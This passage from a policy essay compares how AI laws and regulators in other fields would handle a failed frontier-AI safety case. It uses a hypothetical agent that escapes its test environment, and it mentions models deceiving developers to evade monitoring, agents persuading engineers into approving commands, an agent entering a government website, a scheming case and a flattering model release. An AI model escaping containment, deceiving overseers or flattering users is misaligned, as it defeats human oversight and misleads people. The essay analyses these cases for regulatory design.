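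The fines are also larger, up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in sales, the maximum would be €300 million.

These provisions do not form a reversion rule, because nothing connects them. If a developer outside the code cannot show that its measures are adequate, the Commission can fine it or restrict its model, but has no ready-made safeguards to impose in the meantime. Legislators could connect the provisions by letting the Commission write common rules in advance and apply them to any developer whose own measures it had found inadequate. The Commission would still have to work out what the rules should require.

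### Enforcement since August

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, but by November the debate was still about what its officials could see. Hungary had proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, according to Martino Lena. She agrees that access is necessary but thinks it won't be enough. Under the code, for example, developers are expected to justify how much risk they accept, but they have discretion over what counts as an adequate justification.

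Two of her examples come from OpenAI's published account of GPT-6 Astra's safety tests. When Astra refused to carry out a dangerous task, OpenAI counted the refusal as a successful completion, assuming the model could have done the task. This is cautious because it may overstate the danger but is unlikely to understate it. OpenAI also reported that monitoring Astra's reasoning had become harder and less reliable, and released the model anyway, relying mainly on the model's good behaviour. Both decisions may be defensible, but another company could make the opposite choices.

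Martino Lena considers it too optimistic to ask regulators for fixed safety standards when the technology moves so fast. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which developers have to make safety judgements. Every developer would say what it had decided at each point and why, so officials could compare companies and spot outliers. This would make the frameworks much easier to judge and help a regulator decide that one had failed, but it would not help the regulator decide what should replace it.

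The Commission's enforcement may also be hard to follow from outside. Its requests for documents need not become public, so other developers may learn little about what it considers adequate until it fines a developer or restricts a model.

### Australia's announcement

Australia plans to regulate in a similar way. On 10 November 2026, its government announced it would legislate mandatory protections for frontier AI and propose a new regulator to enforce them. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), companies would have to publish safety frameworks, secure their models, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly. They would also have to respond to "updated standards and rules" as the technology changes, which could let the regulator introduce fixed requirements later.

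The announcement included no draft law, start date or definition of the companies the law would cover. It promised "significant penalties" but gave no amount. It is therefore too early to tell whether the regulator could reject a weak framework, or what would happen to the developer's models if it did.

On the same day, the government published the recommendations of a review into how an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government health website. The government called OpenAI's disclosure of the incident inadequate and accepted all 18 recommendations. One was to consider mandatory deadlines for reporting misbehaving AI. Another was to explore limits on how the authorities may use information from companies that report incidents and near misses.

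Such limits would help to resolve a conflict in the argument for waiting. The state wants developers to disclose their failures so that it can learn from them, but it also wants to fine them for those failures, which gives them a reason to report as little as the law allows. Australia could protect what a company reports promptly and keep the penalties for concealment, though a reckless company might then escape punishment by confessing early.

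### Tarn under each law

Suppose all these laws were already in force when Tarn's agent escaped. Tarn promises in its framework that it will test its agents in a closed environment, that an engineer will watch every test, and that it "may consider" suspending the agents after a serious incident. Nobody was watching on the evening of the escape.

In California, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for the missing engineer. The promise of a closed environment is harder to enforce, because Tarn did use an environment it believed was closed, and Stelling and colleagues point out that the law is unclear about what counts as violating a framework. The third promise is useless to the Attorney General because Tarn can say it considered suspending the agents and decided not to, so it could run them again the next morning.

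Tarn may not even have to report the escape. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers death or injury from a loss of control, but the agent hurt nobody. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If the agent just found an open connection and used it, Tarn could argue that neither description fits. The state would then not receive the kind of evidence that Singer and colleagues want it to collect. An employee responsible for safety could still report the escape to the Attorney General, and the law would protect that employee from retaliation.

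If the agent did deceive Tarn in this way, the company would have 15 days to report it in California and 72 hours in New York or Illinois. New York and Illinois define the incidents as California does, so they might not hear about a simple escape either. In Illinois, the auditor should later describe the unwatched test as a deviation from the framework, but Tarn might have run the agents for most of a year by then.

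Under SB 813, the certifying body could withdraw Tarn's certificate. The company whose servers the agent entered would then find it easier to sue, which might worry Tarn's investors more than a $1 million fine. But Tarn could keep running the agents if it was willing to take the risk.

The EU could do the most. If Tarn sold its product in Europe and had signed the code, it would have to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. It would then have to send updates at least every four weeks until it resolved the problem, followed by a final report explaining the root cause. The Commission could demand documents and test the model itself.

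Even so, the Commission's powers suit Tarn's product better than they suit its agents. A recall takes a model off the market, but Tarn uses the agents in its own offices. The Commission could ask Tarn to reduce the risk from them, but only after a completed evaluation had raised serious concern. That might take weeks, and officials would then have to design the restrictions themselves.

All of these laws work better when a developer breaks a promise than when it relies on a premise that turns out to be false. If Tarn had kept an engineer at the screen all evening and the agent had escaped through a flaw nobody knew about, Tarn's containment claim would have been just as false, but none of the American framework laws would clearly have let the state fine Tarn.

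### When the developer rewrites its framework

A developer can also end a violation by changing its promise. After the escape, Tarn could publish a new framework in which an engineer watches tests "where appropriate". Under SB 53 it would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it would not need anyone's permission. The Attorney General could still fine Tarn for the earlier unwatched test, but the next one would probably be lawful. Corvin, by contrast, could not make a major change to its model without its supervisor's approval.

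Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had already weakened their commitments without a clear justification. In February 2026, when California's law was already in force, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The law may even encourage vagueness, because a company can be sued over a precise promise but usually not over a statement that it "may consider" something.

The reply is that developers have to be able to change their frameworks, and that outsiders can watch them do it. Tarn should replace a containment promise it now knows it cannot keep. Having to publish a justification makes it easier to tell an honest correction from a retreat, and a developer that lies about its reasons breaks the law. Journalists and researchers can compare the old and new versions of the framework, and customers can ask why Tarn now promises less than its competitors.

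Audits would strengthen this reply, because an auditor can examine internal records, while the public sees only what a company chooses to publish. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a move from transparency to verification. An August 2025 draft of California's SB 53 also had a section on independent audits, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025), but the final law left it out.

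But a weaker framework makes a compliance audit easier to pass. If Tarn promises to watch tests only where appropriate, an honest auditor may have to report that it complied. The Illinois law also lets the developer restrict the auditor's note-taking and redact the published report to protect trade secrets or security. Auditing would fully answer the objection only if the auditor judged whether the framework was adequate and had a standard for doing so.

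A simpler improvement would be to let a developer strengthen its framework at once, but have a weaker version take effect only after, say, 60 days, and only if the regulator had not objected. Until then, the old version would still bind the developer. The regulator would sometimes have to argue with the developer about whether a change weakened the framework, but it would not have to invent a standard, because the developer had already written one and claimed it could meet it.

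Holding Tarn to its old framework would have forced it to keep an engineer at every test, but the closed environment would have been no safer, because that framework relied on the same faulty isolation software.

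## Abolish the tailored route and use one fixed standard

Tarn wrote the safety case that failed, and under every option so far, Tarn would also write the next one. A more drastic option is to stop accepting developers' own safety cases. If a fixed standard is safe enough for a developer whose safety case has failed, the regulator could apply it to every developer from the start.

With one fixed standard, nobody would have to decide whether a safety case had failed. The regulator would save the months that a proper review takes, and outsiders could check compliance themselves. Developers would also work under the standard every day, whereas an untried fallback may prove unworkable when it is first needed.

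Tailored assessments are also likely to be too lenient on average, even if everyone who writes one is honest. Suppose ten insurers each need €500 million of capital, and the fixed formula gives exactly that figure. Each insurer builds its own model, and five of the models give figures that are €50 million too high while the other five are €50 million too low. The insurers with the high figures have no reason to apply for approval, so they stay on the formula. The others apply, and if the supervisor misses the errors, the ten insurers hold €475 million on average. Studies of banks suggest that some also under-report their risks on purpose.

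The choice depends on how often accepted assessments fail and how much harm follows before anyone steps in. For each developer, the yearly cost of a tailored route with a fallback is roughly

V + q × (L + F)

where V is the cost of reviewing the case, q is the chance that it fails that year, L is the harm done before the regulator acts and F is the cost of a spell on the fallback standard. Suppose a review costs $10 million, one case in ten fails, and six months on the fallback costs $100 million. A single fixed standard would cost every developer twice that, $200 million a year. It would still be the cheaper system if L averaged more than $1.8 billion. An escaped agent could do that much damage, but the calculation assumes that the fixed standard would have prevented it.

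### The dog and the frisbee

The best-known argument for simple rules in regulation comes from two Bank of England officials. In *The dog and the frisbee*, Haldane and Madouros (2012) point out that a dog can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics, by running at a speed that keeps its angle of gaze roughly constant. They think bank regulators should also use simple rules, because nobody knows the true probability of a financial crisis.

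A detailed model can do worse than a crude one when data are scarce. Statisticians split a model's expected error into two parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error a model makes on average, for instance because it leaves something out. Variance is how much its predictions depend on the particular data it was trained on. Extra detail usually reduces bias but increases variance, because the model also fits accidents in the data.

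Haldane and Madouros tested this on artificial share prices, for which they knew the correct model. With less than about two years of daily data, a simpler model forecast the size of price swings better than the correct one. The correct model overtook a much simpler one only with more than 100,000 days of data, or about 400 years. Banks typically estimate their credit-risk models from 20 to 30 years of data.

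The two officials then compared two measures of a bank's strength before the 2008 financial crisis:

risk-weighted ratio = capital / risk-weighted assets

leverage ratio = capital / total assets

Suppose a bank has €4 billion of capital and €100 billion of assets, with an average modelled risk weight of 40 per cent. Its risk-weighted ratio is 10 per cent. If the assets are twice as risky as modelled, the ratio should be 5 per cent. The leverage ratio is 4 per cent either way.

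| Banks | Failures | Risk-weighted ratio | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 worldwide with assets over $100 billion | 37 | No significant difference between failed and surviving banks | 1.2 percentage points lower in failed banks, significant at the 1% level |
| About 8,500 in the US, mostly small | 442 | Predicted failure, significant at the 1% level | Not significant, even at the 10% level |

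For large banks, the simple measure was a better guide than the risk-weighted one, which used far more information, but for small American banks it was a worse guide. Risk weights may work better for simple banks. But American banks already had to meet a leverage ratio, which gives banks a reason to buy riskier assets because they must hold the same capital against every asset. If that explains the result, a simple measure may become much less useful once it is a requirement.

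To see which explanation was more likely, Haldane and Madouros tried to predict failures among the small banks with five indicators at once. Estimated from only 100 banks, this model did worse than each indicator alone. With 1,000 banks, it still did worse than a single measure of how much cash and other easily sold assets a bank held. This supports simple rules in general, though not the leverage ratio in particular.

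Later research mostly agrees about large banks. In *Predicting bank failures*, Yang studied 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and found that the leverage ratio was the better predictor for large banks, while both ratios mattered for smaller ones. In *Taking uncertainty seriously*, Aikman, Galesic and colleagues conclude more cautiously that simple methods can "sometimes" beat complex ones, especially when data are limited or extreme losses are relatively common. Their paper is not an independent check, because two of them had supplied the preliminary work behind the comparison of large banks.

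Haldane and Madouros wanted to remove internal models from the rules altogether. They argued that a floor under the models' results would limit the damage but leave all the complexity in place. They also thought the planned minimum leverage ratio of 3 per cent was too low. A ratio above 7 per cent would have been necessary to guard the largest banks against failure, and about 4 per cent would have struck the best balance between missing weak banks and wrongly flagging sound ones. If the leverage ratio is the only rule, setting it at the wrong level affects every bank.

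Frontier AI seems to meet the two officials' conditions for using simple rules, since regulators have few models to study and no record of catastrophes. But the officials could compare simple rules because 37 large banks had failed, and an AI regulator would have to choose its rule without that evidence. The officials also wanted fewer but more experienced supervisors with more freedom to use their judgement, but nobody has experience of supervising frontier AI through a major disaster.

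### Banks' models of fraud and error

Four years after the speech, the Basel Committee proposed ending internal models for operational risk, the risk of losses from causes such as fraud, computer failures and staff mistakes. According to JD Supra, it had introduced the models in 2006 under rules that let banks choose among different methods.

The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) says that banks' models were complex and built in many different ways, which made their results hard to compare and reduced confidence in the capital ratios that depended on them. A regulator can detect this problem without knowing any bank's true risk, because if two similar banks report very different figures, at least one is probably wrong.

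The Committee proposed a single calculation for every bank, based on the bank's financial statements and its record of past losses. The final version of December 2017 lets national regulators decide how to use the loss records, according to the *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* from ORX, an industry association for operational risk.

The new method is much less sensitive to what a bank does. Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope (2016), in *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach*, tested the proposal under hypothetical and realistic conditions and found that it did not respond properly to changes in a bank's risks or distinguish between banks with different risks. Suppose two banks have identical accounts, but one has just installed a system that stops most fraud. Until its losses fall, it must hold as much capital as the other bank. If its regulator ignores past losses,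 the system may never reduce its capital requirement.

The banks could keep their models. *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA* reports that they would use them to calculate the additional capital that supervisors consider for each bank. ORX's *Risk measurement modelling beyond AMA* (2024) found that many banks wanted to adapt their old models for everyday risk management, although they were free to retire them. The Committee had therefore stopped banks from using their own models to set the minimum, but banks could still use them to study their risks. An AI regulator could similarly require a safety case but never let it justify safeguards weaker than the fixed standard.

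### Combustible cladding

In June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. The tower's cladding panels had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns easily.

To support a claim that an external wall was safe, builders in England could have a laboratory burn a full-scale mock-up, or they could rely on a desktop study, in which a specialist argued from existing test results that an untested wall would pass. A developer that used tests of last year's AI model to defend a new one would be doing much the same as a builder relying on a desktop study.

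After the fire, Judith Hackitt reviewed the building regulations for the UK government and recommended restricting desktop studies. In spring 2018, the government's *Approved Document B (fire safety)* consultation proposed new limits on them and asked whether to ban them, either for all fire classifications or only for the full-scale cladding test.

A separate measure made desktop studies largely irrelevant to the cladding on new tall blocks, because builders could no longer use them to justify combustible panels. In October 2018, ministers confirmed a ban on combustible materials in the external walls of new residential buildings over 18 metres (Hansard, 2018). The ban would allow only products in the two safest European fire classes, A1 and A2, and it took effect on 21 December. In the consultation, 69 per cent of respondents had favoured a ban, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Government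 ban of materials rated less fire resistant than A2-s1, d0* (2018).

The government could impose the ban without showing that most desktop studies were wrong. It only had to decide that a mistake on a tall residential building was intolerable and that builders could manage with other materials. The ban made some walls illegal even if they would have passed a full-scale test. The Fire Protection Association lists timber cladding and high-pressure laminates among the materials affected by the restrictions as they stood in 2022.

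It was also difficult to decide which buildings the fixed rule should cover. In 2018, before the ban came into force, a committee of MPs asked the government to include hotels, but the original ban left them out. The UK government's *Review of the ban on combustible materials* explains that ministers did not put forward regulations to add hotels, hostels and boarding houses until 2022.

England also kept a tailored route for buildings where a mistake seemed less dangerous. On residential buildings between 11 and 18 metres tall, builders may still use some combustible materials in a wall system that has passed a large-scale test. But Gowling WLG's *Latest amendments to the Building Regulations* describes a complete ban on panels like Grenfell's, whatever the building's height or use.

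This division is harder to apply to frontier AI. Fire engineers understood tall buildings well enough to write a strict rule for them, but the most dangerous AI models are usually the newest, which developers understand least.

### Do fixed rules go stale?

The usual reply is that fixed rules become outdated and encourage companies to tick boxes. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument in detail for frontier AI. A principle states an aim, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", and leaves the developer to work out how to meet it, while a rule prescribes particular behaviour, such as a specific training method.

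They treat the choice as a matter of degree. For each requirement, they ask whether people understand the risk, whether it is clear what behaviour would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and whether companies already have an incentive to behave that way. Someone must then decide whether legislators, regulators or standards bodies should fill in the details, based on who has the expertise and how often the text will need to change.

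Schuett and colleagues applied these questions to nine safety practices from a 2023 British government paper:

| How specific the requirements could be | Practices | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly specific | Reporting information about models; letting outsiders report ordinary software flaws; marking AI-generated content | Companies already have established practices or standards to adapt |
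| In between | Security against theft and leaks | National security experts know a lot, but AI creates new weaknesses |
| Abstract for now | Policies for handling dangerous capabilities; capability tests; research on risks; preventing misuse; checking training data | The risks and the best methods are still changing |

They call the framework a coarse tool and are unsure exactly where many of the practices belong. They also expect rules to become more specific as good practice emerges and regulators gain expertise.

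Legislators have since set fixed deadlines for reporting, where Schuett and colleagues thought specific rules were most feasible. The EU's code of practice also sets a minimum level of security. But the state laws still let developers choose their safeguards, and Martino Lena considers fixed safety standards unrealistic while the technology is changing so fast. With a reporting deadline, the authorities would have learned of Tarn's escape sooner, but the deadline would not have prevented the escape.

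The history of nuclear regulation partly supports the case against early rules. American regulators began with specific requirements, but these did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and operators found them burdensome. From the 1990s the regulators moved towards broader principles. Schuett and colleagues note that nuclear regulators at first knew more than the industry, because the military had developed the technology. AI regulators start out knowing much less than the companies, so their early rules could be worse.

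Part of the reply depends on Schuett and colleagues' assumption that judging whether a company's precautions are adequate is significantly easier than specifying them. That assumption looks weaker now that the outside review of DeepMind's scheming case has taken months and still left some central terms unclear. If judging a safety case is that difficult, a regulator that accepts one may be relying on the developer's opinion more than it realises.

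The evidence on box-ticking is mixed. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which designed its diesel cars to pass emissions tests while polluting more on the road. Haldane and Madouros instead blame long rulebooks. The international banking rules, for example, grew from 30 pages in 1988 to 616 in 2010. Haldane and Madouros argue that supervisors watching hundreds of small risks may miss a fatal one, and that simpler rules would leave them free to think.

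But banks exploited the short version too. It had only five risk weights, so a bank could make riskier loans within a category without holding more capital. Critics called the rules too blunt, and in 1996 the Basel Committee let banks use their own models for trading risks. An AI regulator that abolished safety cases would probably face the same pressure to bring them back.

### Tarn under a single standard

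If every developer had been under the fixed standard of isolated machines and commands approved by an engineer, Tarn's agent could not have reached another company's servers over the internet. But a developer whose agents only sorted invoices would have needed the same machines and engineers, and Tarn's persuasive agents might still have talked the engineer into approving their commands.

The regulator could deal with the persuasive agents by also requiring a safety case and adding restrictions if the case revealed a danger that the standard missed. Tarn would then keep studying its model, as many banks have kept studying their operational risks. But since the regulator would never relax the standard because of a safety case, finding a new danger could only lead to more restrictions, which would give Tarn a reason not to look very hard.

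## Can a fixed standard be set for frontier AI?

The fixed standard for Tarn's agents, isolated machines and an engineer who approves every command, has so far been an assumption. A real regulator would need a basis for its standard that it could defend against developers who called it arbitrary. Regulators in other fields have aimed for a chosen probability of loss, combined cautious assumptions, divided a tested dose by safety factors, added a margin to an average, or returned an organisation to the last arrangement they had accepted. These methods require different kinds of knowledge, only some of which are available for frontier AI.

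### Aim at a chosen probability of loss

Under the standard formula, European insurers should hold enough capital to have a 99.5 per cent chance of surviving the next 12 months. The formula divides an insurer's business into modules, such as market risk and non-life insurance risk, and estimates a one-in-200-year loss for each. In the market module, for example, the insurer works out what it would lose if shares listed in developed countries fell by 39 per cent, a figure that changes slightly with recent share prices.

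A terrible year for shares need not be a terrible year for floods, so simply adding up the modules would demand too much capital. For two modules that need amounts A and B on their own, the formula is

requirement = √(A² + B² + 2ρAB)

The correlation ρ (rho) expresses how far the two kinds of loss tend to arrive together, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always coincide. Suppose an insurer needs €300 million for market risk and €400 million for non-life risk. Solvency II sets their correlation at 0.25, so the combined requirement is

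√(300² + 400² + 2 × 0.25 × 300 × 400) = √310,000 ≈ €557 million

With a correlation of 0 it would be €500 million, and with a correlation of 1 it would be €700 million.

With more modules, the formula has a term for every pair, and the directive lists the correlations in a correlation matrix. The five main modules form ten pairs. Nobody has records of enough one-in-200 years to measure ten correlations precisely, and the directive uses only three round values: 0, 0.25 and 0.5. A correlation of 0.5 would have raised the requirement in the example to €608 million, so even this formula involves a good deal of judgement.

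European officials tested the formula in five quantitative impact studies between 2005 and 2010. Insurers recalculated their balance sheets under each draft and reported the results. About 2,500 insurers took part in the fifth study. Officials could see which modules produced implausible amounts and adjust them before the law took effect. The studies could not show whether the final requirement matched a one-in-200 loss, because checking that would take centuries.

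The formula also includes a rule, set in advance, for some disagreements between outside assessors. If two rating agencies disagree about an investment, the insurer must use the rating that gives the higher requirement. An AI regulator could copy this rule without knowing any probabilities. If two evaluators reached different conclusions about Tarn's model, the more worrying conclusion would apply until somebody resolved the difference.

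### Stack cautious assumptions

American nuclear regulators wrote a fixed standard when they knew much less about the accident it covered. If a pipe breaks and a reactor loses its coolant, an emergency system floods the core with water, and the operator has to calculate in advance how hot the core would get. eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations, sets the limits, including a maximum calculated temperature of 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) for the metal tubes around the fuel.

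The operator can use a realistic model if it compares the model with experiments, estimates the uncertainty and shows a high probability of staying within the limits. Alternatively, it can use a model with prescribed cautious features, which eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50* sets out. A document from the NRC, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, counts about 40 required or acceptable features. For example, the operator must assume that:

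- the reactor has been running at 1.02 times its licensed power, in case the instruments read low;
- radioactive decay after shutdown produces 1.2 times as much heat as a 1971 standard predicts;
- the most damaging single failure has already knocked out part of the emergency cooling equipment;
- the coolant pumps have jammed or are spinning freely, whichever makes the fuel hotter.

Together, the first two assumptions require the operator to allow for about 22 per cent more decay heat than the 1971 standard gives at licensed power (1.02 × 1.2 = 1.224).

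Nobody has to estimate how likely this combination is. The regulator only has to know which assumptions are cautious, though even that can be tricky. Appendix K requires the operator to assume that every system for reducing pressure in the reactor building works. This is the cautious assumption, even though it sounds optimistic, because low pressure slows the flooding of the core. Similarly, if Tarn uses a second copy of its model to watch the agents, assuming that the model is very capable is cautious about the agents but optimistic about the monitor.

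Appendix K was originally the only option. The NRC explained in the Federal Register (1988) that research had since shown real temperatures would be much lower than the calculated ones. The excess caution restricted some reactors and could lead to worse cooling systems and procedures. One member of the public replied that there was nothing wrong with large margins. The NRC answered that large margins had served the public well in 1974, when there was great uncertainty, but that the money could now do more for safety elsewhere. It added the realistic option, which accepted a model that estimated the 95th percentile of the possible results. Operators could still use Appendix K indefinitely.

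This history suggests that regulators can write a usable standard before the science is mature if they make it very cautious at first and loosen it later. But the regulators of 1974 could already use the physics of heat and water to identify what could go wrong. Without comparable knowledge, an AI regulator could make many cautious assumptions and still omit the one that mattered.

### What operators do when they find an error

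The nuclear rule is more precise than the insurance directive about faults in an accepted model. The operator estimates how much each error or change alters the highest calculated temperature, then follows these steps:

| What the operator finds | What it must do |
|---|---|
| Any error or change that affects the temperature | Report it at least once a year |
| Errors and changes that add up to more than 50°F | Report within 30 days and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action |
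| A corrected result that breaks one of the limits | Report it as a safety event and propose immediate steps to comply |

The rule adds up the sizes of errors even when they are in opposite directions. Suppose an operator finds one error that made the calculated temperature 40°F too low and another that made it 30°F too high. Correcting both raises the calculated temperature by only 10°F, but the rule counts the errors as 70°F. That is above the 50°F threshold, so the operator must report them within 30 days. The NRC reasoned that a large error in either direction casts doubt on the whole model. It admitted that the threshold, which had previously been 20°F, was largely a matter of judgement.

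The NRC can restrict a reactor if the operator's calculations satisfy neither the realistic option nor Appendix K. But an operator with a faulty realistic model doesn't automatically move to Appendix K, so the United States has a fixed standard here but no rule making it the fallback.

The NRC also let operators keep using a heat transfer equation that it knew was wrong. Research had shown that the equation, the Dougall-Rohsenow correlation, overstated cooling under some conditions. Operators who already used it could continue because the other assumptions in the calculation were cautious enough to outweigh the error. They would lose this permission once other changes to the model had lowered the calculated temperature by 50°F or more. The NRC could justify this only because it had its own realistic computer models and could measure how much margin the cautious assumptions left. Nobody can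 measure that margin in Tarn's safety case, so the regulator should not accept a known flaw on the promise that other safeguards make up for it.

Later changes have loosened the standard further. Since 2000, an amendment described in the NRC's *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (2000) has let operators use a power margin smaller than 1.02 if they show that it still covers the error in their instruments. In July 2026 the NRC proposed less cautious assumptions for breaks in the largest pipes, which it considers extremely unlikely. According to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, officials set the size threshold by asking experts how often pipes of different sizes would break. They took the size at which the experts expected one break in 100,000 reactor-years, then raised it to allow for uncertainty and for causes of failure that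 the experts had not considered.

Expert judgement could fill some of the gaps for AI in the same way. But the nuclear experts were judging steel pipes, which age in ways engineers have studied for decades.

### Divide by uncertainty factors

Toxicologists rarely know how much of a chemical a person can safely take in every day, but they often know a dose that did no visible harm to rats. To get from one to the other, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) divides:

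acceptable daily dose = highest harmless dose in the test / (factor 1 × factor 2 × ...)

The usual factors are 10 for the step from animals to people and 10 for people who are more sensitive than average. The agency may add others, for instance if the study was short, even the lowest dose did some harm, or important studies are missing. Suppose rats tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight for 90 days. With factors of 10 for species, 10 for sensitive people and 10 for the short study, the acceptable dose is 50 / 1,000 = 0.05 milligrams per kilogram.

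The factors of ten are conventions, but evidence can replace them one at a time. If researchers measure how much faster rats clear a particular chemical from their bodies than people do, the agency can use that measurement in place of part of the first factor. In 2002 an EPA review also recommended a limit on the method, advising against setting a dose if the factors multiplied to more than 3,000, because the agency would then know too little for the dose to mean much.

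A smaller dose of a chemical usually does less harm, so a regulator can divide a dose by safety factors. It is hard to see what an AI regulator would divide. If no agent escaped during its first 100 hours of testing, the regulator could apply two factors of 10 and make Tarn reset its agents every hour. But an agent that has found a way out may need only a minute to use it.

### How much evidence should displace a default

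A factor of 10 is a conservative default, so someone has to decide when the evidence is good enough to abandon it. A committee of the US National Research Council considered this question in *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), a review of the EPA's methods that Congress had requested. The committee agreed that the EPA should keep its defaults, explain the reasons for them and set out when it would depart from them. It could not agree on the criteria for departing from a default, and an appendix contains two rival essays on what they should be.

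Adam Finkel defended what he called plausible conservatism. He wanted the EPA to choose scientifically plausible assumptions that lean towards protecting health, and to drop one only when there is persuasive evidence for a less protective alternative. Part of the case for caution is arithmetic. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that a chemical causes one death per million people and a 10 per cent chance that it causes 100. The most likely figure is one, but the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9. A regulator that always used the most likely figure would underestimate the deaths from many such chemicals by a factor of about eleven.

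Roger McClellan and Warner North wanted the EPA to make fuller use of the available science, including evidence that falls short of proof. They thought scientists should describe the risk as accurately as they can and let the officials who decide what to do about it choose how cautious to be. If the scientists reported only the 100 deaths, the officials would not know that the chemical was probably a hundred times less dangerous than that figure implies, and might neglect a more dangerous one. McClellan had an interest in the outcome because he ran a research institute that the chemical industry funded, but that doesn't make their argument wrong.

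The main disagreement is over how to treat evidence that is good but not conclusive. Both sides could accept the EPA's 1991 decision to disregard certain kidney tumours in male rats when estimating human risk, because the chemicals involved cause those tumours through a protein that people do not produce. The two sides would disagree if a new study suggested, without settling the matter, that a chemical was less dangerous to people than to rats.

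Tarn's regulator will face many cases of the second kind. A week after the escape, Tarn might report that the agent had exploited a setting on one badly configured machine and that the other machines were safe. Finkel's approach suits this case better, because the regulator can't yet check the claim and Tarn has a strong interest in being believed. But McClellan and North's approach seems better for writing the standard. If officials build caution into every number without recording it, their successors won't know which numbers they can safely relax.

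*Science and Decisions* (2009), written by a later committee of the same council, was closer to Finkel's position. It recommended that the EPA keep its defaults and replace one only if the alternative was clearly superior, meaning clearly more plausible. It also drew attention to "missing" defaults, which are assumptions the agency makes without stating them. For example, the agency in effect treated a chemical as harmless if nobody had studied it properly. Developers can easily make the same mistake by leaving an untested ability out of a safety case, as though the model did not have it. A fallback standard should state explicitly that a model is presumed to have an ability until tests show otherwise.

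### Mark up an average

The EU charges importers for the greenhouse gases that factories abroad emit in making steel, fertiliser and some other goods. An importer without verified figures from the factory uses a default value. Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2025/2621* (2025), a Norwegian page on the EU regulation, explains that officials set this default at the producing country's average plus a mark-up, because importers of the dirtiest goods would use the default if it were too low.

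For steel, the mark-up is 10 per cent in 2026, 20 per cent in 2027 and 30 per cent from 2028, according to Eurometal's *Provisional CBAM calculation values pass committee vote*. If a country's average is 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, the default rises from 2.2 to 2.4 and then 2.6. S&P Global's *Fertilizer goods gain lower markups to default values, to curb price increases* (2025) reports that the mark-up for fertilisers is only 1 per cent, to limit price increases. The size of the mark-up therefore depends partly on how much more buyers can afford to pay, as well as on how much emissions differ between factories.

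Officials had trouble verifying data from individual foreign factories, so they based the mark-up on how far factories inside the EU differ from the EU average. They phased it in partly because there might not be enough qualified verifiers at first, and it would be unfair to charge importers extra for lacking a verified figure when nobody was available to verify it. An AI regulator would face the same shortage of independent evaluators.

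Officials had several ways to deal with poor data. Eurometal's *Draft CBAM default values act clarifies revision logic* reports that if they had more than 30 data points for a product from one country, they could replace the original default with the 90th percentile, provided that the percentile was higher and the country supplied more than 3 per cent of imports. If the data are too unreliable to set a default, the law uses the average of the ten exporting countries with the highest emissions for which reliable data exist. An importer that does not know where an ingredient was made must use the highest figure for any country, so that nobody gains by claiming ignorance.

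A fixed table also needs maintenance. The first version was missing some values, and rounding could have produced inconsistent results. Europalov describes a correction under which an official registry calculates the marked-up figures instead. The European Commission lists the correcting act under July 2026, seven months after the original regulation.

The EU's rules for biofuels mark up only the part of the calculation that varies most between producers. For biodiesel from rapeseed, the directive gives these emissions, in grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule of fuel:

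| Stage | Typical value | Default value |
|---|---|---|
| Growing the rapeseed | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| Processing | 11.7 | 16.3 |
| Transport | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Total | 45.5 | 50.1 |

The default for processing is about 40 per cent above the typical value. Fossil fuel counts as 94 grams, so typical biodiesel saves 52 per cent, or 47 per cent under the default. Even the oldest plants must reach a saving of 50 per cent. A typical producer at one of those plants would pass with its own measurements but fail with the default, so it must prove its figures to join the scheme.

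An average with a mark-up can still be too lenient. For example, a steelworks that emits 3 tonnes per tonne of steel benefits from a default of 2.6. The method keeps reporting roughly honest across a whole market, but it isn't designed to catch the worst producer. That matters less for carbon, because a tonne does the same damage whichever plant emits it, but one unusually dangerous AI model may account for nearly all the risk.

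### Return to the last accepted configuration

A regulator can avoid calculating anything by requiring the developer to return to the last version of the system that had a valid safety case. Software companies routinely restore earlier versions. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and three days later it began restoring the previous version.

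Of the five methods, only this one sets a different standard for each developer. The standard is still fixed in the sense that matters for a fallback, because nobody has to negotiate its contents after the safety case fails. The regulator already has the old safety case, a description of the old system and perhaps months of records from its use. The American nuclear rule uses the last acceptable model in a related way, as the baseline from which the operator measures every later error.

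Returning to an older model does not help if its safety case relied on the same false premise as the newer one's. The older model may also be able to do more than when the regulator approved it, because people have since found better prompts and built better tools for it. Approval should therefore expire for old versions as well as new ones.

### The default that developers already use

Frontier AI companies already apply one conservative default to themselves. If a company cannot rule out that a model has passed a danger threshold, it treats the model as though it has.

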